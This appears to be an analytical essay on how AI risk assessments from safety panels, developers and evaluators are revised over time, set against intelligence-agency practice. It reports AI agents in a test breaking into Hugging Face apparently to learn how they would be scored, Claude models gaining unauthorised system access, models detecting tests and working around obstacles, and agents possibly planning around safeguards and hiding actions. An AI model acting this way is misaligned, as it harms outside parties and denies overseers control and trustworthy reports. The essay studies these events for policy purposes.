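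Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. He said he had been sending such reports back for years because they contained no intelligence. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that intelligence professionals should judge the quality of analysis, and that the president's advisory board, whose members are political appointees, was no substitute for them (*Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner*, 2026). The CIA's internal review agreed with the board, but the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, led that review, so its findings are unlikely to satisfy anyone who suspects political pressure. *Pulling Reports Playing Politics* (Stabile, Lawfare) examines the report on women and extremism and defends its analysis as strong.

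Cotton's complaint is partly fair, since analysts' time is limited and an agency can decide to stop covering a subject. Those are reasons to commission different work in future, but they do not make an old judgement false. The 2020 drafters predicted that contraceptive shortages would probably undermine efforts to slow population growth, and a reader who had relied on that forecast could not learn from the official's explanation whether it had failed.

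The CIA had used a milder remedy the year before, in July 2025, when it published a critical review of the 2016 assessment that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidential election. Lyngaas points out that the review did not directly contradict any earlier intelligence. The Contrarian adds that it criticised a rushed process with heavy involvement by senior officials, but affirmed strong adherence to tradecraft. Whatever the motives behind the review, readers could compare the criticism with the assessment and decide how much of the original to believe.

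A withdrawal notice can be nearly as useful if it identifies the failed judgement, explains whether the evidence or the reasoning was at fault, and states what readers should believe instead. The agency also has to look for later papers that repeated the judgement, because retracting the original does not correct them.

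## How scientific panels update their AI assessments

Scientific panels that assess AI publish for a worldwide audience and cannot know who still relies on last year's edition. Readers have to find corrections themselves and work out what they replace. An intelligence agency, by contrast, can send a correction to everyone who holds a copy of the original.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned Bengio to lead it and agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term host (UK government, 2025). The first edition came out on 29 January 2025, followed by two shorter Key Updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025 and the second edition on 3 February 2026.

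### Why the writers added Key Updates

The writers finished the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a chair's note to tell readers that AI had become more capable since his colleagues wrote their risk assessments. He could not say how much the risks had changed, because nobody outside the company knew what o3 could do in practice.

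This was a bridging note, much like the one Cabell sent during the Berlin crisis. Footnotes beside several key findings and at the start of the cyber and biological sections directed readers to it, so someone who opened the report at the cyber section could see that its judgements might already be out of date.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the first Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published the same day, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave another reason to update more often. People soon get used to new abilities, which makes it hard to judge accurately how fast AI is improving. For example, models that reason step by step were a recent development in January and ordinary tools by October.

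The first Key Update runs to about twenty pages before its references, compared with about 230 for the first edition. Eighteen writers worked on it under Bengio, and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gave technical feedback. The update covers only those risks from the January edition that had significant new evidence: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and people's ability to monitor and control AI systems. The second Key Update covers risk management and technical safeguards. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025, last revised June 2026) describes it as the second of two updates to follow the first edition.

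The annual edition goes through more review than the Key Updates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two rounds. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel, senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society read a combined draft. The first Key Update lists no company or civil society reviewers.

The writers have full discretion over the text, so these reviewers cannot block a sentence, as the agency heads who approve an NIE can. When experts disagree about AI, the writers describe the range of opinion and cite research on each side, but they don't say which contributors hold which view.

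### Two judgements in three documents

| | First edition, January 2025 | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI presents "growing but currently limited risks" | Criminal and state-linked groups "are actively using AI models" | "Strong evidence" of such use, but its effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks "remains uncertain" |
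| Biological weapons | AI is "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts | AI "could soon assist users" to develop them | AI may give "substantially more" help than the internet alone, but larger studies are needed |

#### Cyberattacks

According to the first edition, AI systems could handle cyber tasks of low and medium complexity but could not beat human experts. No published system had broken into a real network on its own.

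The first Key Update, in October, dropped the word "limited" and reported that AI systems could compete with top human teams in hacking competitions. In a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. The other main evidence came from AI companies' reports on the misuse of their own models. These frequent reports helped to change a long-range judgement, which is how frequent reports and long-range assessments are meant to work together. The update still described AI systems as having significant weaknesses in carrying out a full attack without human guidance.

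The panel did not quote the January judgement or say that the new text replaced it. It said only that it was covering developments since late 2024, so readers have to compare the two texts to discover that it no longer describes the risk as "limited". The 1961 missile supplement, by contrast, announced its revision in the first sentence.

The October text also included a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. It labelled this "95-100% confidence", although the figure expresses likelihood.

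In February, the second edition cited a more striking case. A developer had reported in November 2025 that an attacker used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The second edition cautioned that a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. It judged AI "very likely" to have contributed to the growth in phishing, but considered its contribution to data theft limited. It added that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

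Sections of the second edition contain a paragraph headed "Updates", which compares the evidence with that of January 2025. The cyber section reports that evidence of attackers using AI in real attacks "has emerged", but the first edition had already included reports of state-sponsored groups using AI to support their hacking. Since then, the evidence had grown and AI had become able to carry out more of an attack. The paragraph would have been clearer if it had said so.

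The second edition's cyber section kept the 77% result from October but dropped the forecast for 2027. That forecast was the only statement in the October cyber section with both a probability and a date, so it was the easiest to check later.

The writers also dropped a useful conditional judgement. In January 2025 they thought AI was likely to favour attackers over defenders only under certain conditions. One was that AI automated the tasks needed for an attack but not the matching defences. The other was that attackers could use the most advanced AI while some defenders could not. In October and February the writers again called the balance uncertain, without mentioning these conditions. Yet in February they described a situation close to the second condition, in which defenders struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers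 do not face. British officials neglected the conditions in their Falklands warning in the same way.

#### Biological weapons

The main new evidence in the first edition was about o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In 72% of cases, evaluators preferred its plans for producing biological threats to plans by experts with a PhD. OpenAI raised its own assessment of the model's biological risk from low to medium, but it had not tested whether the model helped novices. Studies of earlier models had found no significant improvement over plans that people made using only the internet.

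By October there was more reason for concern. One study found that a model outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI had released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give dangerous help, and Google DeepMind had done the same after its tests showed an early warning sign.

The wording moved the other way, from "lowering some barriers" in January to "could soon assist users" in October, so a reader who compared the two might conclude that the writers had become less worried. The October phrase describes a future danger, but elsewhere in the same update they described a present one, writing that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats. In their article that day, Bengio and colleagues described a present possibility, writing that models "could now assist" in developing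 biological weapons. Kent's colleagues had the same problem with "a serious possibility", and stating a probability would have exposed the difference.

The companies' precautions are also weaker evidence of danger than they seem. A careful developer would add safeguards to a dangerous model, but also to a harmless one if tests could not show it was harmless, so the likelihood ratio may be only a little above 1. The three developers acted after similar tests, so their decisions are not independent evidence either.

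The second edition had better evidence. In a new trial, people who used AI without the usual safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet at harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. The second edition notes that earlier trials found little or no effect, but gives them less weight because their samples were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and newer models had overtaken the ones tested. This is close to what ODNI asks of its analysts, since a reader can see both the old finding and the reason for moving away from it. Anthropic ran the new trial on its own model, and the second edition calls for larger studies to confirm the result.

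### What the second edition absorbed

The cyber and biological sections of the second edition contain much of the October evidence, but both describe change since January 2025 without mentioning the Key Update, which hides what changed after October. The Key Update reported a few studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models recognised that they were being tested. In February, the second edition stated that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". A reader who compares the two cannot tell whether the change reflects new evidence from that winter or a firmer reading of existing evidence.

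Different measures can also make progress look like decline. According to the October update, AI systems could complete some programming tasks that take people over two hours. According to the February edition, the figure was about half an hour. The figures differ because the first is for tasks that systems complete half the time and the second is for tasks that they complete "reliably".

The second edition also openly narrowed its scope to risks that arise from the most capable AI. It left out several subjects from the first edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and effects on the environment. It referred readers to a new UN panel for broader concerns, but that panel did not publish anything until five months later. On the omitted subjects, the judgements of January 2025 are still the latest in the annual series, although the second edition did not review them.

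One change will make later comparison easier. The second edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities that the writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The UN panel's two reports of 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. It covers seven areas, including economics, security, human rights and child safety. The panel warned chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Its next annual report is due for a second meeting in May 2027, and the panel also plans to publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues.

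The UN panel's arrangement resembles that of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio, who chairs the report, also co-chairs the panel. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be.

Later in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the panel gave the UN General Assembly a report on AI agents and the risk of losing control of them. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel thinks current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

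The September report seems to add to the July report rather than revise it. The newspaper mentions no July finding that the panel withdrew, and the new findings fit the earlier warning. In July the panel was concerned that safeguards were developing too slowly, but in September it wrote that this was "not only a question of speed", because agents might come to understand the safeguards and plan around them. This matters to governments because faster work on existing safeguards would help with the July concern but might do little about the September one.

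In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. But in September, Bengio said that the three conditions for a loss of control had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

Some of this apparent reversal comes from a difference in definitions. In the February edition, loss of control means that people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The UN panel's definition is broader and covers cases in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Hugging Face attack was eventually stopped, so it does not meet the February definition, but it may well meet the panel's.

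The rest of the difference is real. The February writers knew of these behaviours mainly in rudimentary form, in laboratory settings, and of no fully autonomous attack. Both statements needed amending after July. A notice of this kind, which is invented, would have been enough:

> In February we wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. In July AI agents broke into a company's systems without human direction. We have not changed our definition of loss of control. This attack does not meet it, because people were able to stop the agents.

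#### When the news chooses the topic

A panel that writes about agents just after agents have attacked a company addresses its readers' immediate concern, but the case it starts from is not a random sample of agent behavior. The break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, and Hindustan Times notes that the guardrails, or the lack of them, were part of the test's design. The incident is strong evidence of what agents can do and will sometimes attempt, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. That rate depends partly on how many agents ran that summer without incident. Bengio argues that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, and a count of the other cases would help readers judge how common such behavior is.

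The choice of topic also affects what readers learn about the rest of the assessment. Someone who reads only the panel's interim reports will learn a great deal about agents and may hear nothing about education or human rights until May 2027. As with daily intelligence reports, readers could not tell from the silence whether anyone had checked the judgements on those subjects. The October Key Update partly avoided this problem by reporting that the overall effects on jobs were still limited. A panel could go further and print a one-page list of its main judgements in every update, each marked as changed, unchanged or not reviewed.

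### Authority and speed

Bengio and his colleagues defend the annual report by citing an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that do not work, but those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. A report from more than 100 experts gives governments a common starting point that officials cannot easily dismiss as the opinion of another country's companies. In their article on the first Key Update, Bengio and his colleagues said that the update kept the full report's standards, expert input and international backing.

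That authority depends on who takes part. The United States nominated a member of the advisory panel for the first edition but is missing from the second edition's list, although several leading developers are American.

The process is also slow. The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old when the edition came out. The first Key Update appeared more than eight months after the edition it updated. The number of subjects probably matters more than the number of experts, because a panel can agree on one topic much sooner than on ten. The UN panel also has members from every region, yet it published its report on agents about two months after the break-in.

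A less obvious drawback of wide agreement is that the wording can hide changes in opinion. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that the evidence is "limited and contested", and that description can stay true even when opinion changes considerably. The experts behind the first edition acknowledged that they disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", but readers of the AI report have nothing like the State Department's dated dissent on Iran to check against later events.

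Critics have also objected to the choice of subjects. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, praises the report's conclusions as comprehensive and informative but criticises its focus on technical ways of reducing risk. It also distinguishes reliability from safety. A hospital's AI system might do exactly what its makers intended and still harm patients because overworked staff stop checking its advice.

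The criticism predates the Key Updates, but it applies to them too. The first focused on capabilities and the second on risk management and technical safeguards. News about AI is mostly about new models and test scores, so a panel that follows the news will focus even more on what engineers can measure. The second edition moved in the same direction by dropping bias and privacy, although it did include a section on how societies can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI.

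The Key Updates were still worth publishing. Without the first one, an official would have had to rely until the following February on the January judgement that cyber risks were "limited". Adding the missing references to earlier judgements would take little work and would not require the experts to agree on anything more. Once the writers have settled on a new sentence, they can print the old one beside it and give the reason for the change. If they cannot settle on one, they can tell readers that the old sentence is under review, as Bengio did in his note on o3.

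## How AI developers combine threat reports, model assessments and risk reports

Scientific panels take much of their evidence from AI developers, who publish misuse reports and system cards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it judges how dangerous its models are overall with the safeguards in place.

| | Misuse report | System card | Risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What did users do? | What can this model do? | How large is the overall risk? |
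| Timing | Every few months | With a new model | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
| Main evidence | Cases the developer caught | Tests before release | Tests, incidents and the state of the safeguards |
| Good evidence that | a kind of misuse happens | a model has an ability | the developer's argument for safety holds together, or doesn't |
| Poor evidence of | how common the misuse is | what people will do with the model | dangers outside the report's scope |

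The risk report is the closest of these to a long-range assessment, but its horizon is shorter than an NIE's because Anthropic judges the models it already has rather than the ones it expects to build.

### What detected misuse can show

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. The group's AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it.

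One such case proves that this kind of attack happens, but it can't show how often. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report. That share is probably lower across all misuse, because an attacker who only asked a chatbot for help with an email would not make an interesting case study.

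Anthropic also studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample has a similar problem, because nobody knows what share of such accounts Anthropic catches. There were about 4,200 if it catches one in five, and about 42,000 if it catches one in fifty. If Anthropic doubled its detection rate, the number of bans would double without any change in misuse.

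The only malicious use of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, in the September report is one case of illicit distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The safeguards on those models may be working, but criminals may also have had little access to them or have avoided detection.

Other developers see different parts of the same activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models in one operation. The case studies in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), range from romance scams to covert propaganda. Adding up each developer's cases would count some multi-model operations twice, and each developer may still miss the part that took place on another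 company's model.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on a broader range of evidence, from both Gemini, Google's AI model, and Mandiant, its business that helps organisations after a break-in. Mandiant's investigators can find traces of any company's AI, but only when a victim has noticed the attack and asked for help. Google concluded that attackers were moving from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use. Anthropic similarly reported in September that a method it had first documented in one suspected state campaign in November 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. This agreement strengthens the conclusion somewhat, because the two companies used partly different evidence.

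Anthropic also forecasts in its threat report that more attackers will adopt such tools, but gives no probability or date. The report's account of current attacks is more useful for checking an existing judgement. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, so these cases are consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement in February that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

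### Anthropic's schedule for risk reports

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could do the work of AI researchers, and that the answer depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore promised a separate report on sabotage risk for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It had already tried the format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

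Anthropic has had to publish regular risk reports since February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its voluntary safety framework. Version 3.4 of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since 8 July and requires a report every three to six months. Each report includes every model in public use on its coverage date, which is at most 30 days before publication, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic added the coverage date in July so that drafters would not have to work in last-minute developments. The cut-off date for intelligence in an NIE serves the same purpose.

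Two events require an analysis between editions:

- Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts in ways its developer or a reasonable observer would find clearly objectionable. Automated research means that AI does the work of the company's scientists, which could let the company develop later models much faster.

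Anthropic issued an analysis of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but found that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. Because the model was also more capable and worked with less supervision, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It later reworded a sentence that seemed to commit it to more control over future models than it had intended, and dated its corrections so readers could see that the text had changed.

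Both triggers for an early update involve new models. The policy does not require an early update after a serious incident, a failed safeguard or new evidence about an old model, however much it changes the risk. Anthropic generally reports changes to its safeguards in the next edition.

A risk report repeats much of what is in the system cards, but it also covers models that have no system card because the developer never released them. The most capable model in the August 2026 report was an unreleased internal model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report's coverage date, 15 July, came before the release of Claude Opus 5. To judge Opus 5, a reader has to start with the August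 report and then see what the Opus 5 system card changes.

### From "very low" to "low"

The August report contained a change in the judgement on misalignment.

| Published | Models covered | Stated risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Those in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Those in use, up to Opus 4.6 | "Very low" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
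| August 2026 | Those in use on 15 July, including Model 2 | "Low" |

"Low" means a higher risk than "very low", although someone who saw only the August headline might find "low" reassuring. The heading also changed, from "Sabotage" in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the August edition. Both headings probably refer to the same event, because the policy defines the danger as sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

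Accounts differ on why Anthropic chose "low" rather than "very low". Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes the conclusion of Anthropic's document, which says that the argument supports "very low" but that Anthropic chose "low" out of caution, because of increased uncertainty. Both accounts can be true, since the incidents may have made Anthropic less certain. But new incidents are evidence that models misbehave, whereas uncertainty could also have grown because the tests had stopped working.

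Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

ODNI's analysts would have to state likelihood and confidence separately, perhaps by writing "very low, with low confidence". But doubt about an argument for low risk can also be a sound reason to raise the risk estimate itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. If Anthropic is 99% sure of the argument, the overall chance is about 0.15%. If it is only 90% sure of the same argument, the chance is 0.59%, nearly four times as high. The policy does not ask Anthropic for a probability or a forecast window. If Anthropic had given both, a reader could have seen how much of the change in its estimate came from the incidents and how much from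 the weaker tests.

The rating for automated research is harder to follow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written the day after publication, describes the rating as still "low", but with noticeably less conviction. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside evaluator METR, covers the February edition and gives the earlier conclusion as "very low". Anthropic had rewritten the threshold for automated research in April and again on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. Under the July wording, AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic explained the change in a public log, and there are reasonable arguments for it, but readers comparing the two ratings need to check which wording of the threshold each one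 used.

The most instructive change was in the section on biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers, to stop its models from helping anyone make such a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report and lowered its assessment of how safe the earlier period had been. The February judgement had therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. Because that judgement was already wrong when Anthropic published it, and no new model was involved, neither trigger for an early update would have applied.

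### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability on a scale in its Preparedness Framework. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the level called High. A High model can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex intrusions. At the next level, Critical, a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

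OpenAI assessed the model now called GPT-6 Astra in two stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

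The first notice was a bridging note, like Cabell's memorandum in 1961. The firm judgement followed 25 days later, compared with 15 days for the missile estimate. It began by referring to the first notice, to make clear that it was not a separate finding. This is better practice than that of the scientific panels.

However, "cannot rule out" is a vague phrase. It would have been accurate whether OpenAI thought the chance that the model was Critical was 5% or 90%. The model did turn out to be Critical three weeks later, but one case can't show what the phrase usually means. If OpenAI keeps a record of every model for which it could not rule out a Critical rating, and how many turned out to be Critical, readers will eventually be able to estimate the probability the phrase implies. Until then, it would help if OpenAI published a probability and the date of its next decision.

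Acting cautiously on a provisional judgement also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even work unrelated to security. That disruption seems acceptable for a few weeks, since OpenAI could loosen the safeguards afterwards but could not undo a major attack.

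The Critical rating describes what Astra can do, not how many attacks will happen. Safeguards and limited access are supposed to prevent that capability from leading to attacks. If a misuse report next spring contains no attacks that used Astra, it will not contradict the rating. Anthropic has no equivalent rating because its risk reports do not treat cyberattacks as a separate category of catastrophic risk, which thezvi finds odd. Cyber operations are a large part of Anthropic's misuse report, but its risk report contains no standing judgement that they could strengthen or weaken.

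### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows how well these documents work together when something unexpected happens.

Developers had described parts of such conduct beforehand. OpenAI's High rating meant that its models might be able to break into well-defended systems, but its published plans were largely about people who might misuse that ability. Anthropic had come closer in April, when it wrote that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get past an obstacle, though it was describing its own model and still considered the risk of a catastrophe very low. No single document made the connection between these two findings prominent, but a reader could have inferred that a model with High ability and a habit of working around obstacles might well attack an outside system to finish a task.

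OpenAI and two outside groups, including METR, published their findings on 26 August. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Anthropic had described behaviour with a similar aim in April. The August findings added that such behaviour could spread to hundreds of agents at once and harm a company unconnected to the test.

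OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the breach, according to *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026), so readers had to treat the breach and the Astra tests as separate evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, lists them separately as reasons for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment during training. OpenAI therefore changed its view of its safeguards because of the breach and changed the cyber rating because of the tests.

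The breach prompted Anthropic to search old test records. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, through a mistake in a test's setup. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

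All four incidents with Claude happened in cyber tests with the usual cyber safeguards deliberately switched off. Like the Hugging Face breach, they are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. They are also not fully independent, because similar tests encourage similar behaviour.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating on 14 August, weeks after the breach. The report's coverage date was 15 July, one day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Under the policy, drafters may include later information, but it need not be complete, so it is hard to tell how far the August rating reflects that summer's events. The quick revision was also partly luck, because if the breach had come a month after the report, Anthropic could have waited until the next edition in February 2027 without breaking its policy. The UN panel, which has no such schedule for single topics, wrote about agents in September.

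A third trigger would close this gap, for example: "We will review the misalignment rating within 30 days if one of our models, or a similar model from another developer, gains unauthorised access to an outside system." Anthropic could keep the same rating after the review, but it would have to explain why, and readers currently lack that explanation.

### When the developer writes both documents

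In the US government, different agencies can check one another's work on an estimate. An AI developer runs the tests, investigates the incidents, writes the misuse report, and then judges how dangerous its own products are, while also making money from them. Its judgment is probably biased in both directions, because a company gains when its models look safe and when they look powerful. A misuse report that lists many disrupted attacks is also good publicity for the company's security team.

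*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as more transparent but observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, thezvi expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to disregard the result. Anthropic has rewritten its automated-research threshold twice since February. It explained both changes in public, so they do not prove him right, but an outsider would want to check such changes.

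Developers have answers to some of these complaints. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before it had finished testing, and gave transparency as its reason. A company concerned only with sales would have been unlikely to do this. Anthropic must give at least 200 employees the full text of each risk report and disclose where it has removed material from the public version. Its staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the February rewrite says that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work, and supports the new reports and the move toward outside review.

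The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that its reports contain embarrassing facts, such as the gap in its biological classifiers, which it did not have to reveal in such detail. thezvi was sceptical of the risk reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic has disclosed so much that he would not otherwise have known. But a company can report only the problems it has noticed. Anthropic found the three break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI, and its case for low risk depends partly on the claim that its monitoring would catch serious misconduct.

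Outside reviewers can test that kind of argument. METR saw some unpublished material for its review of the February report and judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. That finding didn't show that the risk was high, so an official who had relied on the "very low" rating should have kept roughly the same estimate, but with less confidence, and expected later evidence to move the estimate further.

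Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that outsiders cannot judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review, but according to thezvi it did not do so for the August report. This is odd, since the pilot appeared with a METR review when the stated risk was lower. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such work and that it is treating outside review as an experiment. It does set demanding rules for the reviewers it chooses, who may have no financial interest in the company and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a nearly complete text.

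Evaluators who run their own tests can discover incidents without relying on the company, which a review of the company's text cannot do. The UK institute found the August incident itself. Outsiders still lack the figures needed to turn incidents into a rate. Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that its answers about the July incidents were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he had requested. It had also not addressed his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside the computer environment it was authorised to use. With that number and the number of times the models ran, an outside analyst could begin to work out whether such failures are rare or whether many more than the four known incidents went unnoticed.

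## How to compare rapid AI measurements with longer forecasts

Outside evaluators often test a new AI model within days of its release, and sometimes before. A forecast for the next two or three years may remain in use through dozens of these tests. Some of the results will be relevant to the forecast, but many will only seem relevant, as happened with a British assessment of AI and hacking.

### A British forecast for 2027

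On 7 May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The minister who presented it called it a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The NCSC judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027". British government analysts use a probability scale on which "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance.

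In the next sentence, the NCSC wrote, without a probability word, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". This conflicts with the previous sentence, because a 30% chance of full automation is also a 30% chance that nobody will need to stay in the loop. A reader who remembered only the second sentence would have thought the NCSC much surer than it was. The NCSC also didn't define "advanced" or specify whether "to 2027" meant the start or the end of that year. It warned that "technical surprise is likely", but didn't say which surprise would change its judgement.

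In January 2024, the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC said it was building on the earlier one but did not report how the earlier forecasts had turned out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete without help. It gives models a set of self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

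| Published or estimated | AISI's result |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The task length doubles every 8 months |
| February 2026 | It has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | A newer version completes it in 6 of 10, and a second simulation in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are both well above the earlier trends |
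| December 2026 | Two OpenAI models break into a hardened simulated network in every completed run |

It was too early in April to conclude that the NCSC had been wrong, although comparing this table with the 2025 assessment might suggest that.

### What conflicts with the forecast

The doubling times can't contradict the NCSC's judgement, because they measure something different. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. A model that improves at each skill may still fail to combine them.

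The April simulation did test the combination. It had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts. But the testers had given it access to the network at the start, so the attack wasn't end-to-end in the NCSC's sense. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

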